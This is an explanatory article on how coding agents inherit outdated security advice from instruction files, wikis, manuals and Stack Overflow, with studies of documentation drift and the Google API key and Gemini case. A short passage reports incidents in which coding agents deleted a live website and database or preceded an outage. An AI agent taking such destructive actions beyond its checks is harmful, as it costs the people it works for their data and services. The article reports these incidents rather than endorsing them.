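# Coding Agents and Outdated Documentation of Safety Controls

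## Coding agents, safety controls and outdated documentation

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop to finish a software task. Some of these tasks involve safety controls, or safeguards, which are mechanisms meant to prevent harm, such as encryption, an access rule or a sandbox (a closed-off area that limits what a program can touch). An agent learns how to set up safeguards largely from text about software, which goes out of date. If it relies on old text, it can produce a safeguard that is weak, inactive or aimed at the wrong thing, while the rest of the program still works.

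Amazon's shopping site had a series of outages in March 2026. Amazon wrote that in one of them an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". It said that this was the only incident to involve AI tooling and that AI-written code played no part in any of them. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and blames a user error that its systems allowed to spread too far. That description fits poorly with its own account, in which the engineer made the error by following an AI tool's advice.

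Amazon published this account to rebut the Financial Times. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, reports that the newspaper had seen internal briefing notes that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, the newspaper also reported that there were four high-severity incidents in one week, one of which left shoppers unable to check out or see prices for six hours, and that somebody deleted a reference to generative AI from the document before the meeting it was prepared for. Amazon says that the meeting was routine and that the Financial Times has since corrected some of its assertions. It also denies having introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day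 rule requiring two people to review changes to critical systems, though this would not contradict Amazon's denial if the rule applies to all engineers.

The dispute is over how many outages AI contributed to. The only information about the wiki is one sentence from Amazon, which gives neither the date of the outage nor the advice. (Roytburg quotes the company as writing "an agent" where its post has "an AI tool".) NDTV describes a fault on March 2 that Amazon's AI assistant Q helped to trigger and that led to about 120,000 lost orders. Neither Amazon nor NDTV identifies this fault as the outage involving the wiki.

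The incident involving outdated documentation disrupted a shop, and nothing in Amazon's account suggests that a security control failed or that an intruder got in. An earlier dispute between the same parties did concern a safeguard. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) retells a Financial Times report that an Amazon cloud service for analysing costs went down in December 2025 after engineers let the company's Kiro coding tool make changes. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls and says that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Neither side mentions outdated documentation in that case.

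### How an agent works and where its knowledge comes from

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the cycle inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists files. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model may request hundreds of calls before it writes a message for the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent product, uses the same kind of loop, which Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides into gathering context, taking action and verifying results.

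The model can use only what it learned in training and what the harness has put into the prompt. To make a web application reject forged requests, for example, the agent can draw on four sources.

A coding agent draws first on its training data, which it can use without looking anything up. This data includes manuals, tutorials, forum answers and other people's code, all from before a cut-off date. The agent can also retrieve documents during a task, from the web or a company wiki like Amazon's, and place them in the model's context. A retrieved page is only as current as its last edit, and if the search uses a stored index, only as current as that index.

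Instruction files, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, are kept with the project and record how the team builds its software and which conventions it follows. The harness loads them at the start of every session, so a wrong line in one affects every task until somebody corrects it. Claude Code also loads notes that the model wrote for itself in earlier sessions, and these can become outdated too.

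Code defines what the software does, so it cannot be outdated, although its comments can be. A project's own code may still reveal little about a cloud service whose defaults changed elsewhere. Despite being current, code has the least authority over the model. Xu and Wu (2026) point out in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* that the harness delivers an instruction file as an instruction, but delivers code as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank system and user instructions above tool output, an ordering known as the instruction hierarchy, so that a malicious sentence in a file cannot take over the agent. The same ordering puts an outdated instruction above the code that contradicts it, and in Xu and Wu's experiments agents mostly followed the outdated file.

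### Controls in the software and controls on the agent

An agent writes some safety controls into the software it is building. It encrypts a database, restricts a file to its owner, or makes a program check the certificate that proves a server's identity. Other controls confine the agent itself, such as permission rules that list the commands it may run, a sandbox around its shell, or a setting that makes it ask a person before it acts. A mistake in the software's controls affects the people who use the software, perhaps years later, whereas a mistake in the agent's own controls matters while the agent is working. Nolan reports that engineer Alexey Grigorev's Claude Code session destroyed a live website and a database of several years' course material, after a setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help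 from Amazon's support staff, and wrote that letting the agent carry out changes from end to end had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

Outdated text affects these controls in different ways. When the agent writes a safeguard into software, what it has read goes more or less directly into the code. The harness enforces the limits on the agent itself, regardless of what the model has read. Anthropic notes that a CLAUDE.md file shapes what the model attempts but does not change what Claude Code allows, so an outdated line in that file cannot loosen a permission rule. Outdated text can still affect these limits when a person (or an agent helping with the setup) writes the permission rule from an old manual.

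### Terms for what goes wrong

*Stale documentation* is text that was correct until a change in the software or in accepted practice made it wrong. For example, a guide from 2000 that recommends the hash function SHA-1 for digital signatures was sound when it appeared, but researchers have since produced pairs of different documents with the same SHA-1 hash. *Documentation drift* is the process behind it, in which software changes but the text describing it does not. Xu and Wu found a short-lived case at Supabase, a database platform. After its developers moved their dashboard to version 19 of the React library, a guidance file for agents continued to list version 18 for 13 days.

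A *security API* is a programming interface that provides protection when used correctly, such as Python's `ssl` module for encrypted connections. *API misuse* is a call that runs but breaks a condition on which the protection depends. For example, when a programmer passes `verify=False` to Python's `requests` library, it encrypts the connection but doesn't check the server's identity. A *deprecated API* is one that its maintainers advise against using and may later remove. Python's maintainers deprecated `ssl.wrap_socket`, which didn't check certificates by default, in version 3.7 and removed it in 3.12.

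A control *fails open* if it lets everything through when broken or misread, like an office door whose electric lock releases in a power cut. It *fails closed* if it blocks instead.

### From a changed program to an unnoticed fault

Documentation drift can lead to a bad safeguard. In a hypothetical file-storage library, for example, the setting `private: true` keeps uploaded files off the public web.

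1. The software changes. A new version replaces the setting with `access: owner` and, so as not to break old configurations, ignores any setting it does not recognise.
2. The text does not change. The project's instruction file still gives `private: true`.
3. The agent reads the text and trusts it, in the sense that it acts on the line without opening the library's source.
4. The setting is wrong. The library skips the unknown line and falls back on its default, which is public.
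5. No check notices. The tests upload a file and download it again, and both operations work.

Harm occurs only if all five conditions hold. If the library had rejected unknown settings, the agent would have hit an error on its first run, and agents usually look for the cause of an error.

There is some direct evidence that models trust outdated text they are given. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reports an experiment by Weng and colleagues, who changed the signatures of Python helper functions (the arguments that each function expects) in 17 examples and then gave two models retrieved snippets. Given only outdated snippets, one model wrote calls incompatible with the current function in 15 cases and the other in 13. Given only current snippets, neither did so. With no snippets, the models also tended to fail, but not by calling the obsolete version. The outdated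 snippets led them to make that specific and plausible mistake. Adding current snippets to the outdated ones cut the incompatible calls by 47 to 65 percentage points, so the models did not simply stick with the old version when they could see both. Seventeen hand-picked cases are weak evidence of how often this happens in real projects, and both models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen and GPT-4.1 mini, are well behind what developers use in late 2026.

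Human review is the usual safeguard, and it works best on code that looks wrong. David Loker of the code-review company CodeRabbit told Nolan about an assistant's code that looked valid but rested on faulty assumptions about the company's systems. The code might have passed a quick review, but it would have brought down the production database. Automated checkers can look for outdated text or wrong settings. They are measured by *precision*, the share of a checker's alarms that are right, and *recall*, the share of the real faults that it finds.

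In Amazon's outage, a person acted on the outdated wiki text and customers noticed the result, which is probably why the public knows about the wiki. A wrong setting that nobody notices leads to no outage, review meeting or newspaper story, so the shortage of public cases is weak evidence that such mistakes are rare.

### Loud and silent failure

The calls in Weng and colleagues' experiment were wrong in a way that is usually easy to notice. If a function now needs three arguments and the program supplies two, Python stops with an error message. The harness passes the message to the model, which can try again. For ordinary calls, running the program therefore also roughly tests the documentation, because a wrong call usually stops the program from doing what the programmer wanted.

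A security call can do what the programmer wanted without providing the protection, and ordinary tests miss this because they exercise what honest users do rather than what attackers do. Suppose an agent follows an old tutorial and stores users' passwords with MD5, a fast hash function from the early 1990s. Users can still register and log in, and wrong passwords are rejected, so every test a developer would naturally write passes, just as it would with a modern password hash. The difference appears only after someone steals the database and starts guessing passwords, at billions of attempts a second against MD5 and perhaps thousands against a hash designed to be slow. Similarly, a program with certificate checking switched off still connects to the genuine server, and the missing check shows only when the program accepts an impostor.

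Backward compatibility makes this worse. Maintainers have good reasons to keep weak functions working, since people still need to read old records and connect old devices. A successful run therefore shows that a function exists, but not whether anyone should still rely on it.

This is a tendency, and none of the work discussed here has measured its size. Jarmak says only that changed signatures are an unusually direct kind of staleness, and that changes to behaviour or configuration may be harder to observe. There are also exceptions. A program that calls `ssl.wrap_socket` under Python 3.12 crashes at once, because the maintainers removed the function. And plenty of outdated advice unrelated to security produces no error either. In Xu and Wu's experiment, 143 of the 160 runs with an unopposed stale file passed their tests. In all 17 that failed, the agent had rewritten existing code to match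 the file.

Whether people notice an outdated safeguard also depends on whether it blocks too much or too little. Suppose a team renames its `deploy` command to `release` and forgets to update the agent's permission rules. If the rules allow only listed commands, including `deploy`, the agent can no longer release anything, and somebody complains the same morning. If the rules allow everything except `deploy`, the agent can run `release` at any time, and nobody has a reason to complain.

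## How documentation of security features falls behind the code

When a programmer renames a function, the compiler or the tests report every call that still uses the old name, usually within minutes. A normal build doesn't check whether the manual is still correct, so somebody has to remember that the manual recommends the function by its old name, find the paragraph and rewrite it. The person who changed the code often doesn't maintain the manual, and the author of a tutorial on another website may never hear of the change.

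Some projects run the code samples in their manuals as tests, and Rust's standard build tool does this by default for libraries. These tests catch a sample that no longer runs, but not one that runs without protecting anything. They also cannot check written claims such as "this key is safe to publish".

### Four kinds of change

The consequences of following old text depend on what has changed since somebody wrote it.

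The simplest change is removing a name, as Python did with `ssl.wrap_socket`. Following old documentation that recommends the name causes a visible error.

A default can change while every name stays the same. Firebase, Google's toolkit for building apps, automatically creates an API key (a string that the app sends with its requests) for each new project. Since May 2024, Google has limited new automatic keys to Firebase-related services. Before then, automatic keys could come without limits, and Google did not change the keys that developers had made by hand. Whether a key has limits therefore depends on when and how it was created, which a manual written in 2023 could not have explained. Because this default became stricter, following old advice to add limits by hand wastes at most a few minutes. Old advice to leave a setting alone becomes dangerous if the default becomes looser. The mistake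 is also hard to see in the code, because a program that relies on a default has no line that mentions it.

Recommended values can change even when the software does not. PBKDF2, a standard method for protecting stored passwords, slows down guessing by repeating a calculation many times. The standard published in 2000 recommended at least 1,000 repetitions. By 2023 the security organisation OWASP recommended 600,000 for the common variant based on the hash function SHA-256, because attackers' hardware had become much faster. A library will accept either number, so comparing its code with documentation that still recommends 1,000 will reveal no discrepancy.

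The hardest change to notice is one in what an object permits, because its name, its value and the code around it all stay the same. An existing key, for example, can start to give access to something more sensitive, as happened with Google's API keys.

### How Google's public keys became credentials

For services such as Maps and Firebase, Google uses API keys to identify which customer's project a request belongs to, so that it can bill the project and enforce quotas. An earlier version of Google's *Firebase security checklist* said that these keys "are not secret" and that developers could "safely embed them in client code", which every visitor can download and read, because a separate mechanism, Firebase Security Rules, controls who can reach the data. It described optional limits on what a key could do as "an additional deterrent".

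Google told developers in its Maps manual to paste their API key into the web page. It also reminded them to restrict the key before launch, as the marketing news site PPC Land points out. But keys created in Google's cloud console were unrestricted by default, and an unrestricted key works with every service enabled in the project.

This advice was reasonable until Google launched the Gemini API, through which programs use its language models. Leon, writing for the security company Truffle Security, describes what can happen in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*. A developer creates a key for a map and puts it in a public web page. Perhaps three years later, a colleague enables the Gemini API in the same project for a prototype. From then on, the key in the web page also gives access to Gemini, although the key itself has not changed and Google sent no warning.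 Anyone who copies it from the page's source can test it with one web request, then read files that the project's owner has uploaded through the Gemini API, use up the owner's quota or run up a bill.

In its Gemini manual, Google did tell developers to keep their keys secure because the API uses them for authorization. This instruction appears in an older version of *Get a Gemini API key*, which includes a sample request for the 2024 model Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each manual was right about its own product. The trouble arose in projects that used both products, and a developer adding a map had no reason to read about language models. Security Rules still protected the Firebase database, as the Firebase checklist said, but it no longer followed that anyone could safely publish the key.

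To find out how many keys this affected, Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of about 700 terabytes of web pages. It found 2,863 live keys that the Gemini API accepted. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google. One of Google's keys had been in the source of a public product page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. Leon used that key to request a list of available models, and Google's server returned the list.

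The count shows that the problem was real, but not what share of the keys it affected, because Leon doesn't report the total number of Google keys in the archive. The count also leaves out mobile apps and the parts of the web that Common Crawl doesn't copy. PPC Land reports that the mobile security company Quokka scanned 250,000 apps and found more than 35,000 different Google keys, but doesn't say how many of those worked with Gemini.

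Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) mentions a Canadian small business with a bill of 10,000 dollars, a developer charged 82,000 dollars within 48 hours, and another who spoke of a million. Truffle Security blames keys copied from public pages. Its evidence is the victims' own messages about the charges, which show that somebody misused a key but not necessarily where the thief found it.

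### Google's response

Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on November 21, 2025. Four days later Google replied that its systems were behaving as intended. This view has some merit, because Google's page about API keys states that an unrestricted key can reach any service enabled in the project, which included the Gemini API. On a narrow reading, the software matched that page and the advice on the other pages was wrong. Leon calls the problem a privilege escalation, meaning that a credential gained powers nobody had decided to give it. This seems a better description of what happened to the owner of a three-year-old map. Google accepted this description after Leon sent examples from Google's own websites, reclassifying the report as a bug on December 2 and as a privilege escalation in January.

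The documentation took longer to change. After Truffle Security published its findings on February 25, 2026, PPC Land checked the two pages that had given the old advice. The Firebase checklist, dated February 26, still told developers that they could safely embed their keys, with no exception for projects that used Gemini. The Maps page, dated February 27, did not mention the risk either. A recent date on a page is therefore poor evidence that a particular sentence on it is current.

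Google has since corrected its *Firebase security checklist*, which now says that only keys restricted to Firebase services need no secrecy and that developers who also use Gemini should create a separate, restricted key for it. Google now tells developers to "make sure" of restrictions that were once optional. But the heading above this advice is still "API keys for Firebase services are not secret", so somebody who remembers the heading, or sees only that line in a search result, will miss the correction.

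Google also changed the software. On May 7, 2026, it began blocking unrestricted keys that had long been dormant, and on June 19 it stopped accepting any unrestricted key for Gemini. Programs that relied on such a key now get an error, whereas before they gave no sign of the danger. AI Studio, Google's site for Gemini developers, now creates a new type of key that works only with Gemini by default and belongs to a service account, an identity with its own permissions. Google announced that the Gemini API would reject all keys of the old type from September 2026.

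By itself, the June cut-off left a gap because old keys with explicit restrictions continued to work. When Google tightened the Firebase default in May 2024, it limited existing unrestricted automatic keys to Firebase services and any other services the project had already enabled. A project already using Gemini would have ended up with a public key that counts as restricted but still allows access to Gemini. Google now tells developers to check which services their keys permit.

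Nobody in these accounts blames a coding agent, but the case would be difficult for one. Its training data may hold more than a decade of pages with the old advice, most of them correct at the time. Reading the project's code wouldn't help, because the code didn't change. The agent would need to know which services the project has enabled and what the key is allowed to access, both of which are in the cloud console. It could look them up if it had access and a reason to suspect something. An agent that enables Gemini for one team's prototype could also turn another team's map key into a credential.

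### How often text falls behind

Researchers have measured drift in several ways, mostly by comparing successive versions of a project. Fluri and colleagues did this in the late 2000s for human-written code and its comments. They found that most edits to comments came in the same revision as the edits to the code they described, but that much new code never got a comment. The first finding covers only comments that somebody edited, so it doesn't show how many comments needed an edit and never got one.

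In *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, De Michele and Tantithamthavorn (2026) examined 29,669 pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes that a project can accept, or merge. Five coding agents wrote them for 2,585 open-source projects between December 2024 and August 2025. Of these pull requests, 63.2% did not change a documentation file along with the code. The share was 55% for new features and about 77% for bug fixes and for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). It ranged from 48% for Claude Code to 73% for Devin, Cognition's agent.

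The paper calls such a pull request "drifted", which it acknowledges is stronger than its measurement supports. Many internal changes need no new documentation. The measure also counts an unrelated line in a change log as documentation, but not a corrected comment inside a code file. The paper has no comparable data for human programmers, so 63.2% may be better or worse than what people do. The agents are from 2025 and well behind those in use at the end of 2026.

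Of the code files that agents changed without changing documentation, 24% appeared within 90 days in a later pull request that included a documentation change. The figure was 48% for files first changed together with documentation. Some of this reflects the habits of whole projects, but a difference of about 19 percentage points remained when De Michele and Tantithamthavorn compared files within the same project (with a wide margin of error, from 3 to 35 points). If documentation isn't updated along with the code, there seems to be a fair chance that nobody returns to it soon. Reviewers had little opportunity to ask for an update, since more than half of the merged pull requests without documentation were merged within five minutes.

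In the study, bug fixes also followed undocumented changes slightly more often. Within 90 days, a fix touched 16.6% of the files changed without documentation and 14.9% of the others. I would not put much weight on this difference as evidence about software safety, because the comparison does not account for the type of task, and a later fix to the same file may have nothing to do with the earlier change.

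### Instruction files as maps and as rules

Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, examined 3,602 instruction files from 3,346 open-source projects. They checked two kinds of statement against the code. Path claims name a file or folder, as in "database access is in `src/server/db/`". Dependency rules state which parts of a program may use which others, as in "the core must not import the user interface".

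The path claims were mostly right. A program looked up 41,090 of them and failed to find 5.3%. The researchers read a sample of the missing paths by hand and found that many were examples or placeholders. They estimate that 2.2% of all path claims were real errors. The estimate was 3.5% for the projects' README files, which people write mainly for other people.

Ghimire and Damian then followed 44,732 initially correct path claims for a median of 1.7 months. Of these, 2.6% became stale, typically within weeks. Developers or their agents repaired 61% of the stale claims, most of them in the same commit (a saved set of changes) that moved the code. The rest were still wrong when the study ended, a median of 59 days after the path had disappeared. This fits the pattern in the agents' pull requests, where documentation that was not updated with the code was often not updated later.

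People maintain paths much better than one would expect of documentation. Ghimire and Damian suggest that this is because an agent with a wrong path fails visibly, and because agents may correct the file themselves during the change. If they are right, agents test the paths by using them, roughly as a compiler checks a function name.

Dependency rules did much worse. Of the 184 rules the researchers could check, 33 (18%) were false when they were written, and nearly all of those stayed false. Only four rules appeared to hold at first and fail later. One of the rules that was false from the start forbade a Go library in business code that already imported it in 107 places. In 26 of the 33 cases, every offending import was older than the project's first instruction file. The true number is probably higher than 33, because a check of 40 rules that had seemed to hold found five with violations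 the program had missed.

These rules were never correct, so they don't count as stale documentation under the definition used here. They are closer to plans. Some authors said so, noting that the team was "actively removing" a library, but most gave no indication. The difference between a plan and a description matters when a rule marks a security boundary. Suppose an instruction file forbids browser code from importing server code, a rule that, if followed, would also keep server passwords from visitors. The rule is useful for new code even if old code breaks it, but an agent that reads it as a description of the existing code may conclude that the boundary already holds and skip the check.

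### Files that nobody revises

Many agents can write a project's first instruction file. The developer types a command, usually `/init`, and the agent inspects the project and summarises it. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) calls it "Init Fossilization" when nobody reviews or updates the result. In 24 of the 100 popular projects studied, the instruction file had only one commit, meaning that nobody had changed it since adding it. All 24 projects had continued to develop, two of them with more than 1,500 further commits.

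A single commit is an indirect sign of neglect. dos Santos and colleagues did not establish that an agent had generated each of the 24 files, or that any line in them had become wrong. Some may have been short, correct and recent. In Ghimire and Damian's larger sample, 38% of the files had never been edited, but half of the sample had been observed for 67 days or less. They also cite a census of 22,854 popular projects in which developers had edited about four in five sets of agent instructions after creating them. A substantial minority of these files seem to go unrevised, but it would take a longer observation period to tell neglected files from new ones.

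### What the measurements miss

Most of this evidence concerns missing names. Ghimire and Damian's path check detects moved or deleted files, the first of the four kinds of change. Another widely cited figure, that 23.0% of repositories contain outdated code references, comes from a search that detects the same kind of change. That figure counts repositories with at least one outdated reference, so it does not conflict with an error rate of 2.2% among individual claims. The check of dependency rules goes further by testing what a sentence asserts about the code, but it covers only imports.

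De Michele and Tantithamthavorn would have counted a changed default as drift if an agent changed it in the project's own code and no documentation file changed with it. But they did not separate such changes from those that needed no documentation, such as a tidied-up loop. The commit count of dos Santos and colleagues shows that a file has not changed, but not what has changed around it.

A recommended value or a meaning may change without leaving a trace in a project's history. When OWASP raised its recommended iteration count for PBKDF2, the programs that used the old count did not change. When a colleague enabled Gemini in the cloud console, the repository with the map received no commit. Its files still matched its code, so all of these methods would have passed the project as consistent.

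The 2.2% is therefore not an error rate for statements about security. Paths are easy to count, and probably well maintained, because a program can look them up. An earlier survey of 2,303 instruction files, cited by Ghimire and Damian, also found that security is a rare subject in them, so even a large sample contains few relevant statements. None of these researchers attempted an estimate for the other three kinds of change, which would require collecting security advice, establishing what each product now does with it, and repeating the work as the products change.

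## Outdated security advice on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers have answered each other's questions since 2008, makes security advice easier to collect. The company behind it has regularly published copies of the whole site, including earlier versions of each post, so researchers can see what an answer recommended and whether anyone changed it. A question can have several answers. The asker may mark one as accepted, and readers can vote on answers and comment below them.

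### How answers go out of date

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, searched readers' comments on answers in an August 2017 copy of the site for "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" and "out of date". They skipped cases where the same word appeared in the question or an answer, since the discussion might be about an obsolete product. This left 52,177 answers. They checked a random sample by hand and found that 75% were obsolete. The false alarms were typically comments that used the word about something else or only predicted that a feature would be dropped.

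In 58.4% of cases, the comment pointing out that an answer was obsolete came within 24 hours of the answer, so the answer was probably already obsolete when it was posted. In one case, a user recommended the C# class `SoapFormatter` for saving data, and three minutes later another user replied that it was obsolete and recommended `BinaryFormatter` instead. That correction has since become bad advice too, because Microsoft declared `BinaryFormatter` unsafe and removed it from .NET 9.

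The 58.4% applies only to answers that somebody flagged, including false alarms. A new answer has the attention of the asker and everyone else answering, while an old answer that has just become wrong may have no reader who knows better. The figure therefore probably overstates the share of outdated answers that were already outdated when posted. The comparison of topics also depends on flags. The tags with the highest rates of flagged answers were node.js (0.36%), ajax (0.34%), and android and objective-c (0.32% each). This order is plausible because these are fast-moving web and mobile technologies, but the rates measure complaints and could be far below the true share of outdated answers.

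Zhang and colleagues also looked for outdated answers without relying on complaints, by checking answers that mentioned RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet protocols. A new RFC can formally replace an old one. Of 21,591 answers that mentioned an RFC, half referred to one that had since been replaced, and only 5.7% of those answers had been updated. Some of the answers that weren't updated may still be right, because a new RFC often keeps most of the old one.

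Flagging an obsolete answer usually doesn't get it updated. In a sample of 669 answers confirmed by hand to be obsolete, somebody updated the answer in 20.5% of cases and added a new one in 6.3%, after an average of 118 days. The researchers found no case in which the asker then moved the "accepted" mark to a better answer. One answerer, asked to make a correction, replied, "I honestly would, but I don't have the time". Often the correction appears only in the comments, which gave an updated solution in 44.8% of cases.

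Most of these answers had nothing to do with security. But 63.8% of them were what Zhang and colleagues call legacy answers, which people can still use although something better exists. Running such an answer may not reveal that it is outdated.

### Obsolete advice and advice that was always insecure

Much of the bad security advice on Stack Overflow was already wrong when it was posted. For example, accepting every certificate to get rid of an error was as wrong in 2010 as it is today. Other advice has become outdated, such as using 1,000 iterations of PBKDF2, which once met the standard. A date or version number on an answer would help readers spot the outdated PBKDF2 advice, but not the bad certificate advice.

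In *How Internet Resources Might Be Helping You Develop Faster but Less Securely*, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) asked 54 participants, most of them students, to add features to an Android app. One of the four tasks involved a certificate error. The first group could use only Stack Overflow, the second only the official Android documentation, the third only two books, and the fourth anything on the web. The researchers had made sure that each source contained a secure solution to every task.

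Of the working solutions, 51.4% were secure in the Stack Overflow group, 65.5% in the free-choice group, 73.0% in the book group and 85.7% in the documentation group. But the documentation group got only 40% of its tasks to work, compared with 67% for the Stack Overflow group. These two groups produced 18 secure working solutions each, but the Stack Overflow group also produced 17 insecure ones, compared with three in the documentation group. So Stack Overflow didn't reduce the number of secure solutions relative to the documentation. It seems to have helped people finish tasks they would otherwise have left undone, but often with insecure code. That is still a bad result, because working code can be released even if it is insecure, while unfinished code usually isn't.

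Acar and colleagues don't report how old the advice was, so their experiment compares sources but doesn't measure the effect of ageing. Better evidence on ageing comes from *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025), which repeated an earlier scan of C and C++ code for weaknesses such as memory leaks and found 30,254 flawed snippets. In 93.1% of them, the flaw was present in the first version, almost the same share as in the earlier scan (92.6%). Memory leaks are faults in any year, so ageing can explain little of this. Cryptography may be different, because the recommended algorithms and key sizes change.

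The best-known figures on cryptography don't separate outdated advice from advice that was always wrong. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier to label security-related snippets as secure or insecure, and searched 1.3 million Android apps for copies. They found security-related snippets in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet. According to Zhang and colleagues, the snippets included outdated encryption protocols and algorithms.

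Jallow and Bugiel could trace 2,370 of the labelled snippets back to their posts, and only 29% of those were insecure, so the 97.9% also does not measure the share of bad advice on the site. It is higher because either developers copied the insecure snippets much more often than the secure ones, or a typical app contained several snippets.

Forced password changes are a clearer example of advice that was once accepted. For *Make Them Change it Every Week!*, Klemmer, Acar and colleagues (2023) asked 18 web developers in 2021 to find online help for designing a login system, then added further search results, for a total of 406 documents. They extracted 272 pieces of advice that affected both security and ease of use, and judged 18.0% of them debatable, a label that covers outdated advice, plain mistakes and advice that suits only some projects. Six documents told developers to make users change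 their passwords regularly, and two told them not to. Researchers had criticised the practice since 1999, and NIST, the US standards agency, relaxed its password rules in 2017. An agent that followed the majority of these eight documents would have chosen the outdated advice, though eight are too few for a reliable ratio.

It can be hard to tell whether advice is outdated or was always wrong. Klemmer and colleagues list security questions ("What was your first pet called?") as outdated advice in one place and as always known to harm security in another. Which label fits depends on whether one considers what researchers knew or what most websites did. Only 13 of the study's 406 documents came from Stack Overflow, so it mainly describes blogs and manuals.

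### Copies that miss the correction

Correcting an answer on Stack Overflow doesn't update the programs into which people have already copied its code. In *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution*, Jallow, Schilling and colleagues (2024) compared all versions of 1.5 million snippets with the code of 11,479 popular open-source projects and found outdated versions in 2,109 of them. Of these projects, 43 lacked a fix that someone had already made on Stack Overflow for a known vulnerability.

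One of the 43 was Apache Lucene-Solr, widely used search software. An answer from 2009, last edited in February 2011, showed how to process XML files in Java. Matching code entered Lucene-Solr in January 2012. Almost ten years after the 2011 edit, a commenter pointed out that a malicious XML file could make the code reveal confidential data, and the answer was corrected in March 2021. The copy in Lucene-Solr was then out of date and still had the flaw it had started with.

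After the insecure code entered the 43 projects, an average of 1,060 days passed before somebody posted a warning on Stack Overflow, and another 296 days before somebody fixed the answer. A developer would have had to watch the page for almost four years to see the fix.

The 43 projects are only 2% of those with outdated snippets, which suggests that most missed edits did not matter for security. But 43 is a minimum, because the method could find only flaws that somebody had noticed and fixed on Stack Overflow. The method also relies on code similarity, which doesn't prove who copied from whom. The direction of copying hardly matters for a coding agent, because an agent that looks through such a project for an example to imitate will find the uncorrected version either way.

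### Why old percentages do not carry over

Most of these figures describe the site at one moment. Jallow and Bugiel reviewed 42 studies of how secure or faulty Stack Overflow code is. They repeated six of them on copies of the site from 2022 or 2023, and four gave significantly different results from the originals.

| Language and measure | Original data | Newer data |
|---|---|---|
| Python: questions with at least one insecure answer | 18.1% (2018) | 4.9% (2022) |
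| C and C++: snippets with a detected weakness | 11,748 (2018) | 30,254 (2022) |
| C, C++ and Android: precision of a detector of insecure posts | 91% (2020) | 11% (2022) |
| JavaScript: average rule violations per snippet | 11.94 (2018) | 28.8 (2022) |

I would trust the Python comparison most, because the replication got the same numbers as the original study on the original data. Even there, the number of snippets fell by more than half while the number of answers rose, and Jallow and Bugiel don't explain why. For C and C++, they used a newer version of the scanning program and left out one filter, so these changes may account for part of the increase. The detector's sharp decline in performance is also hard to attribute to changes in Stack Overflow alone, because it flagged 26,550 posts when they ran it on the original data, whereas its developers had reported 12,458. The JavaScript violations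 are mostly matters of style, such as missing semicolons.

The replications show that a percentage from 2018 means little without its programming language, its detection method and the date of its data. Quoting the old Python figure as current would overstate the problem almost fourfold. The replications don't show whether Stack Overflow as a whole has become safer or more dangerous.

The two studies whose results held were both about misuse of cryptography in Java, and one was the Android study by Fischer and colleagues. Jallow and Bugiel could not repeat the studies because the original classifier was not available. They instead checked by hand whether the old snippets had changed, so "held" means only that few snippets' security labels changed. Of the 687 traceable snippets labelled insecure in 2016, nine had become secure by September 2023. Of the 16,343 snippets in the second study,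 eight changed their label in five years.

This is good evidence that insecure cryptography answers stay insecure. We can't infer from it what share of today's answers are insecure, because nobody classified the 24,767 answers with relevant tags that the site gained after the 2016 copy, an increase of 87.6%. The replication also didn't repeat the analysis of Android apps, so the 15.4% and the 97.9% still describe apps from 2017 or earlier.

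Stack Overflow's current answers may affect a language model less than the copies in its training data. These could include old versions of answers and the same code in projects that never received the fix.

### From the forum to the agent

Outdated Stack Overflow answers can reach a coding agent through its training data or through live search. Researchers have measured parts of both routes, but none of the studies covered here traces an outdated answer through an agent into a finished program.

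The closest evidence on what models learn from Stack Overflow in training comes from *Just another copy and paste?*, a 2024 paper. It used security-related Java questions from the forum as prompts for ChatGPT and compared 108 of the generated snippets with the forum's answers. ChatGPT's code had fewer vulnerabilities, and only 25% of the vulnerabilities appeared in both sets. If ChatGPT had mainly been repeating the forum's answers, the overlap would probably have been larger. But it could have learned its other mistakes from other Stack Overflow answers, or from copies of answers in open-source projects, and the comparison doesn't show whether it did.

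*Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) cites another comparison, in which model answers were worded much like Stack Overflow's but were not reliable. A model trained on the forum would be expected to use similar wording, but two answers to the same question tend to resemble each other anyway. Models often write vulnerable code, but a flaw in the output isn't enough to identify the training text it came from. ChatGPT in early 2024 was also far behind the models in use at the end of 2026.

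The search route is easier to observe. Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021) studied how Google ranked cryptography examples from Stack Overflow. Insecure examples appeared among the top results, and people clicked on them more often than on secure ones. An agent writes its own queries and may choose among the results differently, so these click rates may not apply to agents.

Retrieval can also make code safer. *SOSecure* (2025) describes a system that gives a model relevant Stack Overflow discussions, and reports significantly fewer vulnerabilities in the resulting code on several datasets. In Weng and colleagues' experiment, outdated snippets led models to write outdated calls. The two results are compatible because the effect of retrieval depends on the retrieved text, and a discussion can contain a warning that the answer's code lacks.

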